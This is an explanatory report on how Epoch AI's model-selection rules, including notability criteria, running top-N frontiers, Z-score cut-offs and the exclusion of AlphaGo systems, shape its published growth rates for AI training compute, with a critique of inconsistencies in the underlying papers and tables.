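# How Epoch AI selects the models behind its AI growth trends, and how the selection changes the growth rates

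## What does Epoch AI count as a notable, frontier or large-scale model?

Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that gathers data on the development of artificial intelligence and publishes it for anyone to reuse. According to its *Making sense of AI*, it began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who recorded facts about machine learning models, and it became an organisation after the success of a 2022 paper on computing power. That paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), analysed 123 systems. The list of those systems grew into a public database, which held 3,731 models on 27 November 2026, according to *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the database's fields.

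Epoch uses the database to measure how fast the computing power used for AI is growing. It publishes several growth rates because it fits trends to several groups of models, each with its own inclusion criteria. These criteria have changed since 2022 and are not always consistent across Epoch's pages.

### Training compute and its growth rate

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some developers publish this figure. For other models, Epoch estimates it where it can, using methods described in Epoch AI's *Estimation*.

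One way to estimate training compute is to count the operations. For a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the total is roughly 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and an epoch is one pass through the data. The factor is 6 because, for each example, running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass that adjusts the parameters takes about four. The other main method, based on hardware, multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that peak they actually reached, typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs. Epoch prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing that share.

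Meta disclosed enough about Llama 2-70B to estimate its training compute by both methods. In Epoch AI's entry for the model, 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens (word fragments) give 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, while 1.72 million chip-hours at 40 per cent of peak speed give 7.7 × 10^23. When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch sometimes infers compute from the model's scores on standard tests.

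To get a growth rate from these figures, Epoch fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date:

log10(C) = a + b·t

Here C is training compute, t is time in years, a sets the height of the line and b is its slope. A rise of 1 in log10(C) means ten times as much compute, so b is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, and compute on the fitted line grows by a factor of 10^b each year. A doubling adds log10(2), about 0.301, to log10(C), so it takes log10(2)/b years, or 12·log10(2)/b months.

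Growth of 5x/year corresponds to a slope of log10(5), or 0.699 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, and a doubling time of 3.61/0.699, or 5.2 months. The dashboard in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* offers all three units, and in November 2026 it showed the trend for frontier language models since 2020 as 5x/year, 5.2 months or 0.7 OOM per year. The rounded slope is the least precise of the three, because anything between 0.65 and 0.75 rounds to 0.7, and that range runs from 4.5x to 5.6x per year.

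Each model in the sample is one point on the chart, so the slope depends on which models Epoch lets in.

### All models, and three groups within them

The conditions for entering Epoch AI's database are easy to meet. The *Inclusion* section of its documentation lists three: reliable evidence that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning, a component that learns, and an actual training run, not just a theoretical description. As of 13 June 2026, 3,545 models had met them, including many that Epoch came across while studying other topics, such as algorithmic progress or AI for biology.

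Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) names three subsets. Notable models meet at least one of a list of criteria for influence, performance, use or cost. Frontier models ranked near the top by training compute when they were released. Large-scale models were trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, which Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) describes as roughly the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In late November 2026, the database had 1,128 notable models, 138 frontier models and 521 models that had passed or might have passed 10^23 FLOP. The last count includes models such as Anthropic's Claude 3, which very likely passed that threshold but whose developer disclosed too little for an estimate.

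These groups are only roughly nested. A large-scale model counts as notable only if it also meets a notability criterion. A frontier model need not be large-scale, because the leading models of earlier years fall well below the large-scale threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Epoch knew of just two models above that threshold in 2017, and hundreds have passed it since.

A model counts as a frontier model if, when it is released, its compute ranks among the highest of any model so far, for example in the top 5. It keeps that status even after larger models overtake it, but each new frontier model raises the amount of compute that later models need to qualify. In a 2024 report on compute growth, Epoch AI said it had come to prefer a running top 10 because the rule is simple, is less sensitive to outliers and to models with low compute, and matches what its researchers intuitively regard as the frontier.

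The 10^23 FLOP threshold is fixed, so more models exceed it as training compute grows. As of April 2024, Epoch AI had counted two models above the threshold released in 2020 and more than 40 released in 2023. Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, used an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 500 times the threshold. A fixed threshold is useful to a regulator who needs to know how many models have reached a given size, but it is a poor basis for a growth rate because models just above it keep joining the sample, however far ahead the largest models are.

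### The notability criteria

Notability is the most elaborate of the three rules. Under the documentation of June 2026, a model is notable if it has any of the following:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model trained to date, whichever is greater;
- more than a million people using it each month;
- state-of-the-art results, usually shown by a score on a recognised benchmark;
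- an equivalent level of historical significance;
- notability at least as great as the other criteria imply, in the judgement of Epoch's staff.

Once the most expensive model costs more than $100 million, the 1% clause sets the cost threshold, which then rises with the highest cost to date. Costs had passed that level by September 2025, when Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars. If the most expensive model cost $300 million, a new model would have to cost at least $3 million to qualify by cost. The test is hard to check from the published data because Epoch has cost estimates for only 225 models in its database.

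A model counts as "state of the art" if there is good reason to believe it was the best in existence at some task of genuine interest. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has at least 100 citations, has at least 10 submissions from three or more research groups, or is a key result of a paper published in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Epoch can waive the benchmark requirement when other evidence is convincing. For example, it accepted GraphCast, a weather forecasting model, based on comparisons using a weather database that is not itself a benchmark.

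The historical significance criterion covers models such as the many early neural networks that performed worse than rival techniques but still shaped later work. Epoch looks for evidence of this influence in textbooks, reviews and the citations of later notable models. Staff can also use their discretion to include models that meet none of the other criteria, such as one that offers the best performance for its price on an important task without holding the record. The database has a field for the criteria each model meets, but its listed values do not include discretion, so users cannot easily filter out models chosen that way.

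Two of Epoch's examples illustrate the criteria. Epoch includes *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, a paper on a system that learned to play games, because the paper has more than 5,000 citations and the system advanced the state of the art in autonomous gameplay. Epoch excludes *Scaling scaling laws with board games* because its models are small, it is not highly cited, and its author was studying how performance scales, not trying to set a record.

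Developers often release a model in several sizes, or publish several checkpoints from one training run, and Epoch AI favours the version that used the most compute unless another is notable in its own right. According to the *Epoch Database Guide*, which dates from 2023 and early 2024, Epoch flagged smaller versions to exclude them from statistical analysis, so that a single architecture would not weigh too heavily in the results.

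### How the rules have moved

Epoch has stated its rules in the 2022 paper, the guide, the 2024 report, the current documentation and successive versions of the FAQ on the database's web page.

| Date | Source | Citations needed | Meaning of "frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Sevilla and colleagues | over 1,000 | statistical cut-off, under the name "large-scale" |
| February 2024 | Epoch AI, guide | over 1,000 | no definition |
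| 2024 | Epoch AI, report | over 1,000 | top 10 |
| September 2025 | Epoch AI, FAQ | over 1,000 | top 10 |
| June 2026 | Epoch AI, documentation | over 5,000 | top 10 |
| July 2026 | Epoch AI, FAQ | over 1,000 | top 10 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI, FAQ | over 1,000 | top 5 |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI, FAQ | over 1,000 | top 5 |

The two citation figures cannot both be current. Epoch repeats the higher one when explaining why the game-playing paper qualifies, so it is not a misprint. The FAQ's list of criteria matches the list in the early-2024 guide almost word for word and omits the cost test, which another answer in the same FAQ includes. Most likely, Epoch raised the citation threshold in the documentation and never updated the FAQ's list. It is unclear when Epoch raised it. As of May 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* had three dated entries, none of which mentions citations.

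The cost test is easier to date. The guide, last edited in February 2024, does not include it, but in October 2024 Epoch listed high training costs among the grounds for notability.

Epoch narrowed the frontier from the top 10 models to the top 5 between late July and early October 2026. The changelog has a May 2025 entry on the frontier rule, but it records only that Epoch "clarified" the criterion, and the cut-off was 10 both before and after. Anyone comparing Epoch's figures across 2026 should therefore check whether each uses the top 10 or the top 5. Readers can still reconstruct the top-10 group from the release dates and compute estimates in the data.

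Another difference is that the 2022 paper used what it called a subjective selection for models from 2020 onward, because citations and historical importance were hard to judge for recent work. Citations take years to build up, and the higher citation threshold makes them even less useful for selecting new models, which have to qualify by their cost, users or performance instead.

### Coverage and accuracy

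Epoch can apply its criteria only to the models it has found. Its staff search literature reviews, conference proceedings, news coverage, company announcements and benchmark results. They aim to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months.

Epoch considers its coverage best for language and vision models since 2018, with 1,801 language entries and 536 vision entries in June 2026. It rates coverage from 2010 to 2018 as fair, with 131 language models and 152 vision models. Only 215 entries of any kind date from before 2010, and most of those came from textbooks and reviews rather than a systematic search. Coverage of more specialised fields, such as audio generation, is probably worse in every period.

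A model also needs a compute figure before it can appear in a trend. In November 2026 the database had one for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38%.

Those figures vary a lot in quality, so Epoch labels them by how certain they are. Since June 2024, each label has meant a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. The label applies to the least certain of three quantities (compute, parameters and dataset size), which is usually compute. If compute grows at 5x/year, an error of a factor of 3 equals about 8 months of growth, a factor of 10 about 17 months, and a factor of 30 a little over two years.

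Some of the most important models have compute estimates in Epoch's least certain category. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, based on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time, and labels the estimate Speculative. Taken literally, that label means the true figure could be anywhere from about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the figure for GPT-3, to about 6 × 10^26. GPT-4 counts as a large-scale model at either end of that range, but at the low end it might rank below several earlier models and so might not be among the largest of its day.

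## How did the 2022 paper separate large-scale models from the rest?

In the 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues tried to settle a disagreement about how fast training compute was growing. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez plotted 15 systems released since 2012 and found a doubling time of 3.4 months, which is more than 11x/year. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required training a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3. Sevilla and colleagues summarise Lyzhov's result as a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020.

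Both analyses focused on the largest models. OpenAI chose well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail to estimate it. It listed some important low-compute results separately and left them off the chart. One was the original 2017 transformer, which used about 8 × 10^18 FLOP. A translation system on the chart used almost 900 times as much. Lyzhov compared even fewer models, only the largest at each end of a short period. GPT-3, the largest of 2020, needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that was the largest of 2017.

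Sevilla and colleagues thought both analyses had too little data and wrongly assumed a single trend. In their view, companies began training a separate group of much larger models in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo. They called these models "large-scale", meaning large for their time, and the others "regular-scale". Many of the early large-scale models fall below the 10^23 FLOP threshold that Epoch uses for the term today.

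### Scoring each model against its neighbours

The authors gave each of their 123 milestone models a Z-score, which measures how far a model's compute lies from the average of models released at around the same time:

Z = (log10(C) − m) / s

C is again training compute, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of log10(C) among the model's neighbours in time. Suppose m is 20, which corresponds to 10^20 FLOP, and s is 1.5. A model then has Z = 0.76 if it used 10^21.14 FLOP, about 14 times 10^20 FLOP, and Z below −2 if it used less than 10^17 FLOP.

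The authors removed models that scored below −2. These often came from new areas of research, such as poker, the card game Hanabi and hide-and-seek. Among models from 2016 onward, they classed those that scored above 0.76 as large-scale. They kept the high outliers because they wanted to study the models pushing the limits of the field.

In the text of the appendix, a model's neighbours are those released within 1.5 years of it, but the table of definitions gives a window of 2 years. Anyone trying to reproduce the classification would have to try both. The number of models removed for low compute is also inconsistent, with 5 in the text and 7 in the chart's caption.

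According to the 2022 paper, the window extends both before and after a model's release, so a model's label depends partly on models released later. The newest models in the dataset could be compared only with older ones. Because compute was rising, they looked larger for their time than they would once later models were added.

Sevilla and colleagues first looked at the chart and decided which models were outliers, then chose Z-score thresholds that would select those models automatically. They describe the original choice as intuitive and the Z-score as a justification after the fact.

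In a single bell-shaped distribution, about 22% of models would exceed the cut-off of 0.76. In the paper's revised sample for 2016 to 2022, 20 of 83 models (24%) did. The number of models above the cut-off is therefore no evidence that they form a separate group.

### Two groups with different growth rates

Before 2010, compute doubled every 21.3 months across 19 models, roughly in line with Moore's law. For the later period, the paper's summary table gives these results:

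| Group | Models | Doubling time | 95% CI | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular-scale, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 months | 4.3x/year |
| Large-scale, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 months | 2.3x/year |

The intervals come from 1,000 refits on resampled data. In each refit, the authors also multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2, to allow for errors in the estimates.

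The regular-scale row seems to combine figures from two different fits. Its compute range ends at 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which the fitted trend would have reached by about 2015. A more detailed table has a fit to 72 regular-scale models from 2012 to 2022. That fit has the same doubling time, 5.7 months, but a narrower interval of 4.9 to 6.7 months and a compute range that ends at 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The narrower interval is probably the right one. The tables also differ on the number of large-scale models, from 16 to 20, and on their doubling time, from 9.9 to 10.7 months.

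The 2022 paper's main evidence that large-scale models form a separate group is that the regular-scale trend barely changed when they appeared. From 2010 to 2016, compute doubled every 5.3 months across all 20 models. From 2016 to 2022, it doubled every 5.9 months across 60 regular-scale models, or every 6.7 months with the 19 large-scale models included. This evidence is suggestive at best. The interval for the earlier doubling time runs from 3.9 to 8.5 months, so the data fit a continuation of the old trend with or without the large-scale models.

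It is also uncertain whether the large-scale models really grew more slowly, and Sevilla and colleagues say the apparent slowdown may be noise. If it is real, they suggest that possible causes are the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large computing clusters, limits on budgets, and large models that companies never disclosed. The large-scale group also mixes different kinds of system, with game-playing programs prominent early on and language models later. When the authors fitted 13 game-playing systems separately, they found no consistent trend, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.1 OOM per year.

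### Moving the cut-off

The first version of the paper did not test other thresholds. A revised version added two lower ones and refitted both groups for 2016 to 2022:

| Cut-off | Large-scale models | Large-scale doubling time (95% CI) | Regular-scale models | Regular-scale doubling time (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months (7.6 to 21.9) | 63 | 6.0 months (4.6 to 8.5) |
| 0.6 | 26 | 10.7 months (7.8 to 19.5) | 57 | 6.0 months (4.6 to 8.6) |
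| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months (8.3 to 22.1) | 51 | 6.7 months (4.9 to 9.9) |

The result does not depend much on the exact cut-off. Lowering it to 0.54 adds 12 models to the original 20 but lengthens the large-scale doubling time by only 1.3 months, far less than the width of any of the intervals. The authors did not try a stricter cut-off.

The three cut-offs cannot show that there are two kinds of model, because they all divide the same models by the same score and would produce an upper and a lower group even if compute were spread continuously. Sevilla and colleagues name 13 models that could reasonably go in either group, including the language models Megatron-LM and Turing NLG, the image generator DALL-E and the game-playing system OpenAI Five. If large-scale models were a distinct class, few models should be this close to the boundary.

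The confidence intervals do not solve this problem either, because they leave out any uncertainty that comes from picking the outliers by eye. The procedure described in the paper resamples the models and varies their compute estimates, but it does not choose the threshold again. A better test would have been to fix the threshold using models released up to, say, 2019, and then check whether later models still fell into two groups.

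In a summary on Epoch's website, Sevilla and colleagues call the division into three eras (before deep learning, deep learning and large-scale) one of the paper's "more speculative" contributions. They think the trends are at least somewhat robust to the choice of threshold, but describe the exact threshold as "still debatable".

### Refitting the period of the 2018 analysis

To see why their growth rate was lower than OpenAI's, the authors refitted the trend using only their models from roughly the period OpenAI had covered. These run from AlexNet, an image classifier from September 2012, to AlphaZero, a system from December 2017 that plays board games. The 31 models gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the 3.4 months OpenAI found with 15. Using about twice as many models, chosen mainly for their influence, made little difference. The doubling time rises to 5.7 months only when the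 fit includes later models.

The authors then fitted the years after AlphaZero separately:

| Group | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 3.7 months (2.8 to 6.2), 31 models | 4.5 months (3.3 to 7.1), 62 models |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 months (3.2 to 7.8), 24 models | 4.2 months (3.1 to 6.0), 47 models |
| Large-scale | 3.0 months (2.1 to 3.5), 7 models, from September 2015 | 8.7 months (5.4 to 14.6), 15 models |

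Sevilla and colleagues interpret these figures in two ways. There may be a single trend that slowed after 2017, as the row for all models suggests. Or there may be two trends that OpenAI combined, so that a few very large models at the end of the period it studied made the whole field seem to be growing faster than it was.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" favours separate trends for large-scale models and the rest, because Lyzhov had already found that the single trend did not continue after 2017 and because the large-scale models seemed to reflect a sharp break in funding. The paper cites rough estimates that AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million in 2017, AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, cost $12 million in 2019, and GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020. Those figures show unusual spending on AlphaGo Zero, but they fall from one model to the next, which fits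 a single exceptional project at least as well as a lasting new class of expensive models. The paper acknowledges that this is hard to judge without inside knowledge of the companies.

The single-trend reading has trouble explaining why the fitted line drops between the two parts of the period, since a trend that had only slowed would not drop. Across the whole period from 2012 to 2022, compute doubled every 5.7 months, which is slower than in either part and possible only with such a drop. The earlier line ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the later one starts at about 5 × 10^19, a factor of 20 lower.

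Separating the groups makes the drop smaller but does not remove it. For regular-scale models, the earlier line ends at about 10^20 FLOP and the later one starts at 2 × 10^19, a factor of 5 lower. The slowdown also remains, but only among the large-scale models, whose doubling time rises from 3.0 to 8.7 months, with intervals that do not overlap. The evidence for this slowdown is thin, because the 3.0-month figure is based on seven models released in little more than two years.

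### Record-setting models

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that DeepMind introduced in 2017, affect all of these comparisons. They make OpenAI's trend steeper because they come near the end of its period, and they make later growth look small in Lyzhov's analysis because they come near the start. Sevilla and colleagues tested how the two systems affect the trend in record-setting models, meaning those that used more compute than every model released before them. Selecting models this way requires no Z-score or threshold, but it leaves very few to fit, and the researchers warn that outliers are likely to dominate the result.

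| Period | Record-setting models | Doubling time | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2016 | 7 | 7.2 months | 3.1 to 11.9 months |
| 2016 to 2022, all records | 7 | 8.5 months | 2.3 to 19.3 months |
| 2016 to 2022, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 9 | 7.5 months | misprinted |

Removing the two AlphaGo systems eliminates two records but adds four, raising the total from 7 to 9. The four are later models that had not qualified because they did not exceed the AlphaGo systems' compute. The straight line then accounts for 93% of the variation in log compute, up from 66%, and the doubling time is almost the same as in 2009 to 2016. Among record-setting models, the case for a slowdown after 2016 therefore depends heavily on these two systems.

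The paper's text gives a doubling time of one year for the fit that includes them, but its table gives 8.5 months. The table is more likely to be right, because it also lists a slope of 0.4 OOM per year. A doubling time of 8.5 months corresponds to 0.42 OOM per year, which rounds to 0.4, whereas a one-year doubling time corresponds to 0.30. The growth rate is 2.7x per year if the table is right and 2x per year if the text is.

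The interval for the fit without the AlphaGo systems is clearly a misprint, because it runs from 6.1 to 7.1 months and the median is 7.6. The slopes in the same row range from 0.3 to 0.6 OOM per year, so the upper limit should be between 10 and 14 months. By 2024, Epoch AI had replaced the Z-score rule with the running top 10, but it still had to decide whether to include the two AlphaGo systems.

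## How much does the growth rate change when the rule changes?

In 2024, Epoch AI fitted its trends again, using compute estimates for 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. The 2022 paper had only 98 for the years since 2010. Epoch recommended 4x to 5x/year as a summary of recent growth, but the individual fits range from 3.7x to 9.5x per year:

| Group | Period | Growth rate | Interval |
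|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x/year | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Large-scale models, 2022 Z-score rule | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7x/year | 3.4x to 4.0x |
| Running top 10 | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x/year | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Running top 10, recent | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x/year | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x/year | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Top 10 language models, recent | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x/year | 3.1x to 7.3x |
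| OpenAI's top models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3x/year | 2.5x to 10.2x |
| Google DeepMind's top models | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9x/year | 3.8x to 6.1x |
| Meta AI's top models | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1x/year | 4.8x to 10.1x |

These are 90% intervals, except possibly those for top language models and for Meta, which Epoch labels 90% in the text and 80% in its summary. If the summary is right, the 90% intervals for those two are wider than the ones shown here.

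### Two rules on the same data

The cleanest comparison is between the Z-score rule, which picks models well above the average of their time, and the running top 10, because Epoch applied both to the same data over the same period. The Z-score rule gives 3.7x/year and the top 10 gives 5.3x/year, and the intervals do not overlap. Over five years, these rates compound to about 690-fold and 4,200-fold growth, a sixfold difference due only to the choice of rule.

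The two rules measure the growth of different groups of models, so Epoch's reasons for switching to the top 10, such as its simplicity and lower sensitivity to outliers, do not show that 5.3x is more accurate than 3.7x. Epoch's researchers also found that the top 10 better matched their idea of the frontier, but this is weak evidence, since they had chosen the Z-score threshold by intuition too.

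Epoch published a growth rate of 2.3x/year in 2022 and 5.3x/year in 2024, but only part of the difference comes from the rule change. The 2022 figure covered large-scale models from 2016 to 2022. The same rule gives 3.7x/year when applied to the later data over the longer period. On a log scale, the changes in data and dates therefore account for more than half of the difference.

### Cut-offs, dates and domains

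Changing N in the running top-N rule makes little difference to the growth rate. For every N from 5 to 20, Epoch AI found a rate between 5.15x and 5.44x per year. Over five years, total growth at the higher rate would be only 1.3 times that at the lower rate. Epoch says it tested N from 1 to 20 but gives no results below 5, where a single unusual model would have the most influence.

The choice of period changes the growth rates more, and in opposite directions for the two main groups. The top 10 grew by 6.9x/year (90% CI 5.9x to 8.0x) up to June 2020, compared with 4.2x/year since about 2018. Notable models grew by 3.2x/year (2.7x to 3.8x) up to June 2020, compared with 4.1x/year over the whole period to May 2024. Fits made in mid-2020 would therefore have given clearly different rates for the two groups.

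It is unclear whether the growth rate for notable models increased. For those released since February 2022, the rate is 4.4x/year, with an interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. Epoch preferred a single exponential trend for the whole period but could not rule out an acceleration.

Restricting the sample to language models more than doubles the rate for notable models, to 9.5x/year. Epoch attributes this to language models starting small and catching up with the largest models in other domains around the release of GPT-3 in mid-2020. The trend in the top 10 language models supports this explanation. A single straight line gives 10.0x/year, but a line whose slope can change once gives 5.0x/year after June 2020.

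The 5.0x/year figure is less certain than the slowdown. A trend line that can also jump in June 2020 fits the data about equally well and gives growth of 6.7x/year after that date. Epoch accepts that the data are consistent with growth of up to 7x/year.

For each company, Epoch counted models that had ever ranked in the top 10 of that company's own releases. Counting only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models raises the company's growth rate from 5.3x to 10.9x per year, with an interval of 4.0x to 62.6x. Epoch considered this estimate too noisy and preferred the wider sample.

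### Breaks in the trend and the AlphaGo models

To test whether growth at the frontier had slowed, Epoch compared a single straight line with a kinked line, whose slope changes once, and with a pair of lines with a jump between them. It scored each by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter, so lower scores are better. For the top 10, both alternatives scored better than the single line in all 1,000 resamples of the data.

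The recent growth rate depends on which alternative one picks, and on whether the sample includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero:

| Shape of trend | With the AlphaGo models | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Single line since 2010 | 5.3x/year (4.9x to 5.7x) | 5.3x/year (4.9x to 5.7x) |
| Kinked line, after January 2018 | 3.3x/year (2.8x to 4.1x) | 4.2x/year (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| Two lines with a jump, after mid-2018 | 4.4x/year (3.7x to 5.3x) | 4.8x/year (3.8x to 6.0x) |

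Epoch left the two models out and settled on 4.2x/year. It argues that the two are not typical of modern machine learning. They learned to play Go by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. As in the 2022 data, they also distort the trend both before and after their release.

Leaving out the two AlphaGo models makes a large difference to recent growth only if one assumes that the trend cannot jump. Epoch's main text compares kinked lines, which have no jump, and on that comparison the exclusion raises recent growth from 3.3x to 4.2x/year. With the AlphaGo models in the sample, however, lines with a jump score better than the kinked line (195 against 201, where lower is better) and give 4.4x/year. Without the two models, the kinked line scores slightly better (202 against 203), so the best-scoring estimate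 is 4.2x/year.

Excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero may matter even less in newer data. In 2024, Epoch AI put both models above 10^23 FLOP, more than ten times any earlier model. Epoch AI's later table of notable models, which runs to September 2025, lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20, both less than a hundredth of the old figures. With the new figures, they rank fifth and tenth among the models in the table released by the time they came out, so they are no longer outliers. Epoch AI does not explain the revision in the table, but it may have stopped counting the game simulations.

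*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found a slowdown in this data before Epoch did. It counted only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A kinked line fit the data better than a straight one by 32 BIC points, where a difference of 5 to 10 already counts as strong evidence. Epoch's footnote describes these models as "within 10%" of the record, which sounds like a minimum of 90%, a much stricter rule.

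Epoch objects that Lohn's rule is more sensitive to outliers than a running top 10, and this seems right. An outlier takes up one place in a top 10, but under Lohn's rule it sets the threshold for every later model until another model breaks the record. By the compute estimates of the time, a model released after AlphaGo Zero could have matched the largest model from before the two AlphaGo systems and still not qualified. Epoch also found a slowdown in the top 10, with and without the AlphaGo models, so the slowdown does not depend on Lohn's rule.

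### Forecasting from GPT-3

Epoch AI checked its summary rate by extrapolating from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and came out in May 2020. By December 2023, growth of 4x/year would give 4 × 10^25 FLOP and growth of 5x/year would give 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra, released that month, is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This is a weak test because Epoch had fitted the 4x to 5x range to data that included Gemini Ultra.

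A fairer test uses only the growth rates from data up to June 2020. With a growth rate of g and 3.5 years between the two models, the prediction is:

C = 3 × 10^23 × g^3.5

Extrapolated from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra, the 3.2x/year rate for notable models gives about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, roughly a third of Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra. The 6.9x/year rate for the top 10 gives about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, five times that estimate. Actual growth from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra was about 4.3x/year.

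Epoch describes this projection as much more uncertain but still reasonably consistent with the outcome. The outcome does fall between the predictions, but they differ by a factor of 15, and a forecaster could not have known from the 2020 data which to use. The frontier rate gave the less accurate prediction, even though it might have seemed the natural choice for predicting the largest model.

The gap between the projections widens with time. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists among its key findings is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Extrapolating from GPT-3 to that date gives about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 3.2x/year and 6 × 10^27 FLOP at 6.9x/year, a factor of 50 apart. Actual growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was again about 4.3x/year.

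### Later versions of the trend

Epoch AI's current headline figure, 5x/year since 2020, covers only the top 5 language models. On its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch AI puts their total growth over that period at about 10,000-fold. Elsewhere on its website, it gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x per year for frontier language models. The 5x figure matches the 2024 result for the top 10 language models, but the interval is much narrower than the earlier 3.1x to 7.3x. Over five years, the narrower range still allows for total growth of about 1,000-fold to 7,800-fold.

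Epoch AI later fitted a growth trend to 428 notable models released since 2010. The rate is 4.4x per year in the headline of the page presenting the trend, but 4.7x (90% CI 4.3x to 5.2x) in its method notes, probably because Epoch updated one figure and not the other. Both rates are somewhat higher than the 2024 figure of 4.1x.

In a separate analysis of what drives compute growth, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.2x per year, with 80% of resampled estimates between 3.7x and 4.6x. Growth rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the top 5, top 10 and top 15 models. Starting in 2017, 2018 or 2019 also gave similar results.

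Epoch divided the growth between faster chips, more chips and longer training. Changing the cut-off affected these shares more than the overall growth rate. The number of chips accounted for about 48% of growth in the top 5 and 40% in the top 10. That difference may be noise, but it is a reason to check the shares as well as the overall rate when changing the cut-off.

Epoch AI has also applied the top-10 rule separately to models developed in China and models developed elsewhere, using data from January 2025. A model counted as Chinese if at least one of its developers had its headquarters in China. Epoch dropped the notability requirement because Chinese models had been less likely to meet it. After ranking the models by compute, Epoch kept only language and multimodal models released since 2018, which left 49 from China and 60 from elsewhere.

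Because Epoch ranked the models before selecting language models, it left out most of the earlier language models still catching up with the frontier. Including them pushed the 2024 rate for language models to almost 10x/year.

Compute for the Chinese models had grown by 2.9x/year since late 2021, compared with 4.8x/year for the others. Counting only record-setting models (the top 1) gives 3.1x/year for the Chinese models and 4.2x/year for the others. Epoch concludes that the rates are not highly sensitive to the cut-off, which is fair for each rate alone, but the difference between them shrinks noticeably.

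When two fits had nearly equal BIC scores, Epoch used additional tests that could favour the simpler one. Always choosing the fit with the lowest score would have narrowed the gap further, to 3.5x per year for China and 4.3x elsewhere. At 3.5x per year, Chinese models would need about 1.5 years, instead of 2, to reach the level that models elsewhere had reached in January 2025.

### A frontier defined by capability

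Epoch also tracks a frontier based on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rather than on training compute. The ECI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, and a model joins this frontier if it scores higher than every earlier model. The trend is in points per year, so it is not comparable with a growth rate in compute.

The two definitions select different models. Grok 4, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 used the most compute of any in Epoch's table of notable models, but none of them had the highest ECI score at release. OpenAI's o1 already scored well above GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and OpenAI's o3-pro scored slightly above Grok 4.

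Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and record-setting non-reasoning models. The reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the non-reasoning models. The reasoning line uses 13 models from September 2024 to June 2026, and the non-reasoning line uses 10 from March 2023 to February 2025. The periods overlap by less than six months, so the comparison is partly between earlier and later models.

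Epoch's scores suggest that the growth rate for non-reasoning models depends on their release dates. Five of the ten non-reasoning models came out after the first reasoning models, and a line through their scores rises by about 9.5 points a year, compared with about 2.3 for the earlier five. Both slopes are rough, because each uses only five models whose scores are uncertain by several points, but non-reasoning models also seem to have been improving faster by the end. A reasoning model had already scored higher than each of the later five, so none of them was at the overall frontier.

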